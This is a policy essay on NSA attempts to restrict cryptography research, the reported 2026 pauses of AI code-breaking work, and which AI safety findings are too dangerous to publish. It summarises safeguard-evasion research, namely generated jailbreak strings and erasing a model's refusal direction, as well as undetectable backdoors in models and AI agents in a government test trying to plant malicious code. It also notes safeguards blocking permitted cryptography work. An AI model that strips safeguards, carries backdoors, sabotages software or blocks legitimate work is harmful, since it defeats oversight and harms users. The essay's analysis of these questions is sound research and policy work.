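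The IEEE left it to authors to stay within the law. Two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to speak at its next conference on the subject, at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyers thought the researchers would win in court but worried about what a prosecution would do to a student, so Hellman read the papers himself while the students stood beside him. MIT stopped mailing out copies of the RSA report for several months while it took legal advice.

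The government prosecuted nobody. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that applying the arms rules to private cryptographers' ideas was unconstitutional because it forced people to get permission before speaking. Few cryptographers learned of this advice until a congressional hearing in 1980, so they went on fearing the rules for two years.

The government acted more directly against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a cipher device. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act and faced up to two years in prison if he discussed his invention. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested in public, and the government withdrew the order in June. A group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler received an order the same spring. They had no university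 to protest for them, and the government did not withdraw their order until October.

### The voluntary review of 1981

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, called the Davida order a bureaucratic mistake and tried persuasion instead. In a January 1979 speech, he said that open publication might lead foreign governments to adopt stronger codes that the NSA couldn't read, and that papers on code-breaking might expose weaknesses in American systems. He asked academics for restraint and suggested that Congress might otherwise have to restrict a small core of the subject by law, as it had done with nuclear weapons.

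The NSA could also influence research through grants. In 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American basic research, told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his project because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he didn't know what conditions might come with it. The NSF eventually funded the work itself, after newspapers reported the story.

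That year the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its members came mostly from scientific societies and included Hellman and Davida, along with the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. The NSA would tell authors and journals which subjects concerned it, and participating authors would send it their manuscripts. The agency would reply promptly, either raising no objection or asking the author to change, delay or drop something and explaining why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The committee could only advise, and the author and the journal would make the final decision.

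Davida alone dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that any paper had done harm, and that businesses and private citizens needed the public research to protect their own computers.

The scheme affected few papers. The published counts are rough, but the NSA seems to have read dozens of manuscripts in the first two years and asked for changes in only a handful. Many authors never sent it anything. Those who did generally found the agency quick and reasonable, partly because it had little power to delay papers or insist on changes.

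Review declined over the decade as the field outgrew it. Cryptographers in Europe and Israel held their own conferences and had no reason to consult the NSA. Authors also circulated drafts among colleagues long before submitting them to journals, so by the time a reviewer objected, there might be fifty copies in five countries. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its employee Merkle on fast encryption in software. Xerox agreed, but somebody had already given a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

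Voluntary contact had one benefit for academics. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, put a secrecy order on an application by Shamir, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat of the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had invented a way for a person to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. The order forbade the three Israelis to discuss work they had already presented in several countries. American colleagues raised the alarm, and the Patent Office withdrew the order within days, apparently because the NSA had intervened.

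### The export fight and *Bernstein v. United States*

By 1990 the government was relying on export licences. It generally allowed companies to sell software abroad only if its keys were short, usually no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1995 a French graduate student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to find the 40-bit key to an encrypted web session in eight days. American companies complained that they were selling weaker encryption than their foreign competitors.

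The Clinton administration offered the Clipper chip in 1993 as a compromise that provided strong encryption but gave the government a copy of the key. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) notes that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. The government had designed the chip in secret, and Blaze, an outsider, found the flaw soon after obtaining one.

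Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, brought the most important court case. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish a short encryption program and a paper that explained it. The department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Officials then said that the paper had never needed a licence but the code did. They argued that a program is a working device because a computer can run it. Bernstein argued that programmers also read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, so the government was requiring a licence for speech.

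Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with Bernstein in a series of rulings from 1996, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence without firm standards, a deadline or proper court review. But the court withdrew its opinion in September when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

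Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a single technical review, and anyone could post source code online if they told the government where it was. It had taken Bernstein seven years to get an appeals court to rule that he could publish a program a few pages long. His suit was one of several causes of the new rules. Online shopping needed strong encryption, software companies had lobbied for years, and foreign products had made the limits look pointless.

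### The pauses of autumn 2026

The dispute that became public in late 2026 is about breaking codes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that frontier companies and the Trump administration had been discussing it privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

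Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) gives dates for the pauses that two unnamed people provided to Reuters. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one of them, and Google's cryptography research had largely stopped in November. OpenAI had also paused, but the sources did not say when. Grubbs's *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report of 4 December that the NSA wanted any remaining work confined to small teams that cooperated with it.

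No public document confirms these requests, and VandeHei was unsure whether every company complied. The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing the labs down, but DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Several news organisations reported the requests separately, so the agency probably made them.

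On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The newest encryption standards rely on the difficulty of finding the grid point nearest to a given location, which should be hard even for a quantum computer. One paper described a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, found that the attack did not break the American standards.

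No public source directly explains how Anthropic could publish cryptography papers in November after stopping work on cryptography in October. It may have finished the research earlier, since a pause on new work need not prevent the release of old work. The papers also had little to do with what worried the government. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about separate weaknesses that each had found while testing unreleased models. They said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The simplest reading is that officials knew about the lattice papers and did not object. If so, an informal version of the 1981 review was already operating, and the company's best-known results went through it.

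The companies named no algorithms in their joint statement. They said only that the weaknesses lay in the mathematics of some cryptography now protecting the internet, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the new standards.

Like Georgy Flerov in 1942, outsiders had only public material from which to work out the rest. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, compared the algorithms that the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard the same from a source he trusted. On 7 December the New York Times also named elliptic curves as an area of concern.

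The people who could have corrected any mistakes kept quiet. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to the findings if they spoke. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, meanwhile lost more than 20 percent of its value.

### The NSA's proposals and Anthropic's new policy

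The Reuters report of 6 December described three rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography would need a US security clearance. The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. It noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

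Customers felt the effects within two days, when Anthropic changed its rules on 8 December in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, quotes the main provisions. Customers may no longer use Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that it depends on. This applies even to customers in the company's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic says it does not mean to restrict people who add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code. It concedes that the safeguards "may block some non-violative work, including the design of new cryptography", as well as some number theory and complexity theory.

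Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions on its Opus models. This estimate is of little use for judging the effect on research, because cryptographers are such a tiny fraction of Anthropic's customers that the company could block most of their sessions and still stay within it. Grubbs had already heard from colleagues whose ordinary academic requests to frontier models had failed, including some for work that the same models had helped with weeks earlier.

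It isn't clear whether the NSA asked for this policy. The two companies had announced stronger safeguards in their joint statement, and Anthropic has its own reasons not to want customers attacking the internet's encryption.

Also on 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that the government might reserve certain dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories. That would go further than anything the NSA reportedly wants.

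### Arguments over the restrictions

On a podcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. He also described encryption as something of a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong.

There is a good argument behind this. A company can often fix a software bug in days, but a weakness in the mathematics of a standard stays until everyone who uses the standard has moved to another one. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, expressed the difficulty as an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which data must remain secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break it. The data is in danger if

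x + y > z

because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later. Keeping an attack secret can increase z. A published attack might cut it to almost nothing, and then no amount of extra openness would help the people whose messages were already on somebody's disk. American officials also worry that China could steal the companies' work, VandeHei reports, and a small team with clearances gives spies fewer targets.

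Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign AI companies would remain free to do the research. He told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". History supports him only in part, since mathematical discoveries have sometimes stayed secret for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and the MIT group found it independently four years later. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990.

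The weaknesses may not stay secret until organisations have replaced the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will take longer. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that holds for cryptography, Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses before even the best-prepared American companies have finished. It may not hold, because the estimates concern general ability and a rival would have to know where to look, though public guesses about elliptic curves have made that easier.

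A halt to research is also harder to justify than a delay in publication. Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, according to the same source, during which its researchers could not look for related weaknesses or check whether proposed replacements had any. Defenders need that information to decide what to replace first. In terms of Mosca's inequality, the NSA may be increasing y, the time needed to migrate to new cryptography, in order to increase z, the time until the current cryptography can be broken. The two companies made a similar point in their joint statement, writing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them" and citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

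The NSA's critics doubt its motives too. The agency protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to keep a weakness open for its own use. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders can't tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. They showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, and NIST later withdrew the algorithm. This precedent is a reason to involve someone besides the NSA in the decision, but it isn't evidence that the NSA wants to exploit the new weaknesses. The agency has publicly called for everyone with classified systems to replace their encryption quickly, which suggests that it doesn't.

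Foreign researchers have the most to lose. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. The three Israelis faced something similar in 1987, but they were protected by working in Israel and having already lectured on their results. A French or Indian cryptographer employed by an American AI company would have neither protection. Her notes and the model she used would be on the company's computers, and the company could lock her out the day her work was classified. Companies would have to seek exemptions for such people or give the work to Americans.

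Grubbs expects the damage to spread to careers, with some American cryptographers moving to Europe, others joining AI companies to do work that is effectively secret, and talented foreign students staying away. His essay is a polemic written within days of the events, and he offers no data to support these predictions. The one about AI companies seems the most plausible, because young cryptographers who want the strongest tools may soon find them only there.

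### How the two periods compare

| | 1977–1981 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the research | University mathematicians and engineers | AI companies, using unreleased models |
| What the NSA feared | Better foreign codes; exposed weaknesses in American ones | Theft or repetition of attacks on codes in general use |
| How it made its case | Speeches and a committee whose report anyone could read | Private talks that became public through leaks |
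| What it sought | A chance to read papers before publication | A first look at results, clearances for researchers and limits on customers |
| Who could refuse | Each author | The companies, at some risk to themselves |
| Appeal | An advisory committee of five | None known |
| Foreign researchers | Free to ignore the scheme | Could lose access to their work at American companies |

The NSA has far more leverage over cryptography research in 2026 than it had in 1977, mainly because the research now needs expensive equipment. Hellman's students needed only paper and a university computer, and to stop such work the agency would have had to persuade hundreds of people like them. Now it could stop much of the most advanced work by talking to three companies. Cryptographers can still download and run an open-weight model without permission, but the best of these are some months behind the strongest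 closed models.

Companies are also in a weaker position to refuse than professors were, because they want government contracts and want officials not to object to their model releases. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, who copied his article to the forum LessWrong, highlighted its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is true, a company that declined a request about cryptography would have to wonder whether the NSA would do the same to its next release.

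Bernstein's case offers limited protection here because it concerned a man who wanted to publish his own writing. The First Amendment doesn't require Anthropic to let anyone use Claude for cryptography or to publish its own results. Officials may not coerce a company into suppressing speech for them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024, but they may try to persuade it. A company that agrees to a request is unlikely to sue, and a researcher who loses access would struggle to prove that the request was a threat. A formal clearance requirement would be easier to challenge because it would be in writing.

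Cryptographers have started to organise their own reviews. Wheatley (2026), in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*, reported at the end of November that researchers had formed a body to respond to the rumours about AI. Such a group can assess results that companies publish, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group did with the lattice papers. If it had access to the hidden findings, it could also tell the public whether the NSA's secrecy was reasonable, as the 1981 advisory committee was meant to do. Similarly, Soghoian argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government.

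### Which safety tests a code-breaking rule would reach

Anthropic and OpenAI found the undisclosed weaknesses through the kind of testing that AI safety researchers recommend. The companies said they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before releasing them. The NSA's proposals would therefore apply to one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation.

Suppose a nonprofit gets early access to a model and asks it to find a faster attack on a standard elliptic curve. Under a clearance rule, only cleared staff could run the test. If the model succeeded, the NSA would hear about it first, and the nonprofit might not be able to tell the public that the model had a dangerous ability, let alone explain how it had measured it. A failed test could cause problems too, because a list of the attacks a strong model tried without success would help the next person who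 tries. Such tests are a small part of the field, but outside checks matter here because without them a company could release a model with only its own assurance that the model can't break encryption.

Most cyber evaluations test other skills. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, a model has to find badly configured machines and steal passwords, which requires no new mathematics. Even tests labelled "cryptography" usually involve mistakes in how somebody used a sound algorithm. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises released in 2024, has many of this type. A typical mistake is using the same random number in two digital signatures, which lets anyone work out the private key with simple algebra, without breaking the elliptic curve itself. Anthropic's policy permits searching for such bugs, and a sensible government rule would too.

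An automated safeguard has to distinguish the two by the wording of a request, and Anthropic admits that its safeguards may flag permitted work by mistake. An evaluator can't tell from a refusal whether the model is unable to do the task or the safeguard blocked the request before the model tried. Companies can solve this by giving testers a version without the safeguard, as they have done for CAISI's cyber tests. But they said on 5 December that they were adding protections to their internal models too, and they haven't said whether outside testers will get an exception.

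Alignment and interpretability research would mostly be unaffected, with some odd exceptions. Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer could hide a trigger in a model so that finding it would require breaking a cryptographic assumption. One of their constructions depends on a lattice problem. A safety researcher who asked Claude for a way to detect that kind of backdoor could in effect be asking it to attack the mathematics that Anthropic's policy now protects.

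How much further any final rule goes will depend on its wording. A rule that named particular algorithms would leave nearly all safety testing unaffected. A rule about AI systems that discover "weaknesses" could cover the search for ordinary software flaws, which is a large and growing part of both cyber defence and model evaluation. Altman describes encryption as a special case, which suggests the narrower rule, while Smith proposes reserving several capabilities for the state, including code-breaking, which suggests the broader one.

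## Which AI safety findings are dangerous to publish

A new attack on the internet's encryption is plainly dangerous to publish before that encryption has been replaced. Most AI safety findings are harder to judge. A paper on a weak safeguard may help criminals get around it and also help the developer fix it. Whoever decides whether to publish has to guess which effect will be larger.

### The offense-defense balance of knowledge

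AI researchers argued publicly and at length in 2019 about what is too dangerous to publish, after OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Many critics drew their arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released a copy of the model to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

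Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that what holds for software flaws need not hold for AI. They took the idea of an offense-defense balance from international relations, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and applied it to individual pieces of knowledge.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that attackers gain little from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway. A hostile intelligence service may discover it independently, and criminals may share it with each other. Attackers also have to understand and apply a finding, which can take money and skills that a paper doesn't provide. Publication therefore most helps people of moderate ability, who can apply a finding but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the researchers release.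 A new idea mainly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it, code helps weaker groups, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

Much the same is true for defenders, but how much they gain from publication also depends on how many people will then work on a fix, whether a fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. All three favor publishing software flaws, since a company can often write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Defenders gain least from published nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against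 nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to be more like locks than software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out publication's other benefits, such as scientific progress and outsiders' ability to hold laboratories to account, so a net harm to security is not enough alone to justify secrecy.

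They also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everyone publishes. They wanted researchers to ask instead what decision the whole field should make. This is good advice for a field that can coordinate, but a government that controls only its own researchers can't choose for everyone. Szilard's pact to withhold fission papers failed in 1939 because one laboratory in Paris declined to join. A state therefore has to plan around how long foreigners will take to find the same result.

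Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put that time into a formula. Suppose a group that can't read a finding gets an equivalent some other way at a rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has nothing after t years is e^(−λt), so publication adds

gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the finding is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who would wait about 13 months on average, and 0.70 for scattered defenders, who would wait about 17. After one year, publication has added 39 percent of q for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. Secrecy would have held back the defenders more. But small-time criminals with no other source would gain nearly all of q, and if there are enough of them they can reverse the conclusion. Commey wrote about models that anyone can download, and the rates are assumptions, but the same arithmetic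 works for a paper.

Coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, is a compromise between publishing at once and never publishing. The finder tells the developer about a flaw privately, then publishes after a delay that allows for a fix. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) think AI researchers can learn more from computer security than Shevlane and Dafoe believe. They argue that an attacker may still find a hidden flaw, but they don't recommend immediate publication.

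Commey's model shows how long such a delay should be. If developers finish fixes at a rate of μ per year, attackers rediscover the flaw at a rate of λ, and the finder publishes after τ years, the chance that the fix comes first is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If λ = 0.95 and a developer needs three months on average to produce a fix (μ = 4), delaying publication by one month gives the fix a 27 percent chance of coming first. A six-month delay raises that chance to 74 percent, and permanent secrecy raises it only to 81 percent. Most of the protection comes in the first six months, provided that somebody is working on a fix.

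### The H5N1 papers

Biologists had to decide whether to publish potentially dangerous findings in 2011, when two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam gave the virus three mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel between cages. The airborne strains consistently shared five mutations. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put the H5 surface protein on the 2009 pandemic flu virus and found that four mutations in the protein let the hybrid spread. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

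The US government had paid for some of the work, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011, officials announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers while the government looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year.

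The board voted again on revised versions of the papers at the end of March 2012, backing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the members had heard new arguments that knowing the mutations would help people watch for a dangerous strain. Officials had also failed to find a practical way, under export and public-records law, to share the details only with selected scientists. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to get the result it wanted.

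The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his revised paper to an American journal would be an export of sensitive technology and that he needed a licence. He said he would publish without one, then applied under protest and received it in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been right to require the licence. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the licence was required.

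Shevlane and Dafoe's factors are inconclusive here. Few laboratories could have made these viruses in 2011, so most attackers would not have had the knowledge without the papers. But most also lacked the training and equipment to engineer a flu virus, so they could not have used the papers. The real worry was a state programme or a skilled insider. Defences were slow, since a new flu vaccine takes months to make. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled a list of H5N1 mutations for laboratories to look for. But as critics such as the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued, a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus, and samples often reach a laboratory too late for anyone to act on them.

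The review also came too late to keep the results secret, because Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The board could withhold only the methods. Once it turned out that nobody could share the methods selectively, the board had to choose between releasing all of them and releasing none.

### US policy since 2012

American policy has since shifted its focus from papers to experiments. In March 2012 the government began to review federally funded projects that involved both one of 15 dangerous agents and one of seven kinds of risky experiment. In October 2014 it paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. The White House published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect a year later.

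On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy. The office missed the deadline, and at the start of 2026 the suspension was still in force and there was no new policy. *Science* reported in July 2025 that the National Institutes of Health had halted dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

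Restricting which experiments can be run solves the problem of partly public results, because a blocked experiment produces nothing to leak. But officials then have to judge a finding before anyone has made it, and cautious officials will stop useful work. The 2026 pauses in AI cryptography research have the same advantage and drawback.

### Sorting AI safety findings

Unlike with viruses, the main defender against a flaw in an AI model is often a single company that runs the model on its own computers and can change it for every customer overnight. The company can't change weights that people have already downloaded, so a flaw may be safe to publish after a month if it affects a hosted model but still be dangerous years later if it affects an open one.

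Alignment methods are almost useless to criminals, and rival developers are the people most likely to exploit them. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide a model's training, grew largely out of alignment research and then made chatbots good enough to sell. A rival that copies such a method gets a better product, which usually also behaves better.

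Interpretability looks just as harmless, with occasional exceptions. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that 13 open chat models each represented refusal as one pattern in their internal activity, and that erasing this pattern made the models rarely refuse. The discovery helps developers see how shallow their safeguards are, but it also gave everyone else an easy way to remove them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability, where knowledge gained for defence can be used to attack.

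Research on safeguard weaknesses is inherently risky to publish. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues generated strings of odd characters that made models answer requests they would normally refuse. They developed the strings on open models and found that many also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems. They told the companies before publishing. The companies could easily block the published strings, but the method could generate new ones, so there was no complete fix to wait for. Secrecy would have given the companies some time, but it would also have let customers believe the safeguards were stronger than they were.

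Most of the danger in publishing weapons-related tests comes from the procedures and transcripts. An attacker could use the result alone only to choose which model to try, so testers can usually publish it without the other material, as UK AISI does.

Incident reports are the safest findings to publish and among the most useful. Attackers learned little from the report that AI agents in a British government test had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, but other testers needed it to check their own experiments, and open-source maintainers needed the warning.

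No American rule yet covers all these kinds of findings. The judgments in the table are inferences from the wording of the 2026 orders and proposals and from what security agencies have restricted before.

| Finding | Who gains most from publication | Would a secrecy rule probably catch it? | Cost of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Other developers | Rarely; a treaty on AI research might | Each developer has to rediscover the method or do without it |
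| Interpretability | Other researchers; sometimes people who strip safeguards from open models | Rarely, unless the work uses an unreleased model | Fewer ways to check whether a model is deceiving its testers |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Developers of hosted models; attackers if the model is open | Probably | Customers trust weak safeguards, and other companies repeat the flaw |
| Weapons-related tests | The public, from results; attackers, from procedures | Almost certainly | Outsiders can't check a company's or an agency's verdict on a model |
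| Incident reports | Other developers, testers and victims | Sometimes, if the incident involved a real intrusion | Others have the same accident |

The rule's wording matters most for findings about safeguard weaknesses and weapons tests, because these include both information worth hiding and information the public needs. An official who must either classify or release a whole document will tend to classify all of it.

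### Kantrowitz's weapon of openness

Judging findings one at a time overlooks how secrecy affects the people who practise it. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wrote about this in *The Weapon of Openness*, a 1989 essay published by the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. He argued that a country that keeps its technology secret will in the long run fall behind one that doesn't, even in weapons.

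Kantrowitz's main reason is that secrecy makes some mistakes harder to correct. People readily correct ordinary errors because nobody important minds, but powerful people want to keep what he called "cherished" errors for the sake of money or reputation. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at meetings and in journals, while in a secret project the critic can't call on outside experts and the side with more political strength wins. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism, so both grow, and the organisation carries its bad habits into the next project.

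Kantrowitz thought the Manhattan Project succeeded because its scientists brought their habits from open universities and the war gave them a reason to behave well. In his view, secret research can work for a few years while such habits last, but secrecy eventually destroys them. He found support even in Admiral Inman's warnings that public cryptography would help foreign governments. If those governments' secret agencies could miss what a few mathematicians found in the open, Kantrowitz asked why the NSA couldn't miss it too.

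Will Bradshaw, who reviewed Kantrowitz's essay for readers worried about dangerous knowledge, found its argument attractive and distrusted it partly for that reason. Kantrowitz gave few examples and even fewer sources. Bradshaw also pointed out that private companies develop most of their products in secret and don't seem to decay as Kantrowitz predicted. Perhaps this is because companies lose business to competitors when they make mistakes, while government projects face no similar penalty.

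A further objection is that the NSA and the big defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. The harm from secrecy may be steady rather than growing, and a government could reasonably accept steady harm as long as the benefit exceeded it. Bradshaw agreed that this was probably the main uncertainty. Nobody has good evidence on it, because that evidence would have to come from the secret organisations themselves.

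The Clipper chip and the Oak Ridge uranium plant both support Kantrowitz's claim about mistakes, which is stronger than his claim about decline. Testing AI models involves many judgments that could become cherished errors. An official who has declared a model safe, or a company that has spent a billion dollars on one, won't want to hear that the test was broken.

### Proposals to restrict AI research by treaty

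Some of the people most worried about AI want the state to reduce research on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit whose staff expect AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it.

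Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. A limit on computing alone would not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After t years, a model that once took 10^24 operations takes

10^24 / 3^t

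which falls below 10^22 after a little over four years. By then, someone could build a banned model without coming under monitoring at all. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits until it was watching home computers. So they would also prohibit research that makes general AI systems more capable, along with research that would help people evade the treaty. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

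Enforcement would directly affect researchers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Inspectors could interview scientists, work permanently in companies' offices, run monitoring software on work computers and have AI systems read the code. Organisations doing permitted research similar to the banned kind would register their plans in advance and submit results before publication. Staff at some of these organisations might have to work in secure rooms without their phones.

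Intrusive methods are tempting because research is easy to hide. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, which a university group can afford. Scher warns that governments could use intrusive methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Classification and the treaty both limit what researchers may do, but classification lets a government continue the work and hide it from rivals, while the treaty would stop the work everywhere and require rivals to show each other enough to prove they had stopped. Foreign inspectors would see things that security agencies now guard, and Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks.

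The halt is supposed to make time for alignment research, but alignment researchers would still come under suspicion because they have the same skills as the people who make models more capable and sometimes do the same experiments. A reviewer of an early proposal for reinforcement learning from human feedback could have correctly called it either safety work or capabilities work. If penalties included prison, as Scher thinks plausible, many researchers would stay well away from the boundary between the two. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but doesn't estimate how much safety research would be lost as well.

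Kantrowitz warned that secrecy slows technology down, but the treaty's supporters can accept that because they want slower progress. His warning about bad judgment applies to them too, as Bradshaw saw. A coalition that decides for decades which research is safe would need critics who understand that research, but it would have made much of it illegal.

### Company secrecy and the METR redactions

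AI companies withhold safety findings without any order from a government. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Often findings go unpublished because a paper takes weeks to write and a busy team may have more important work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two other reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

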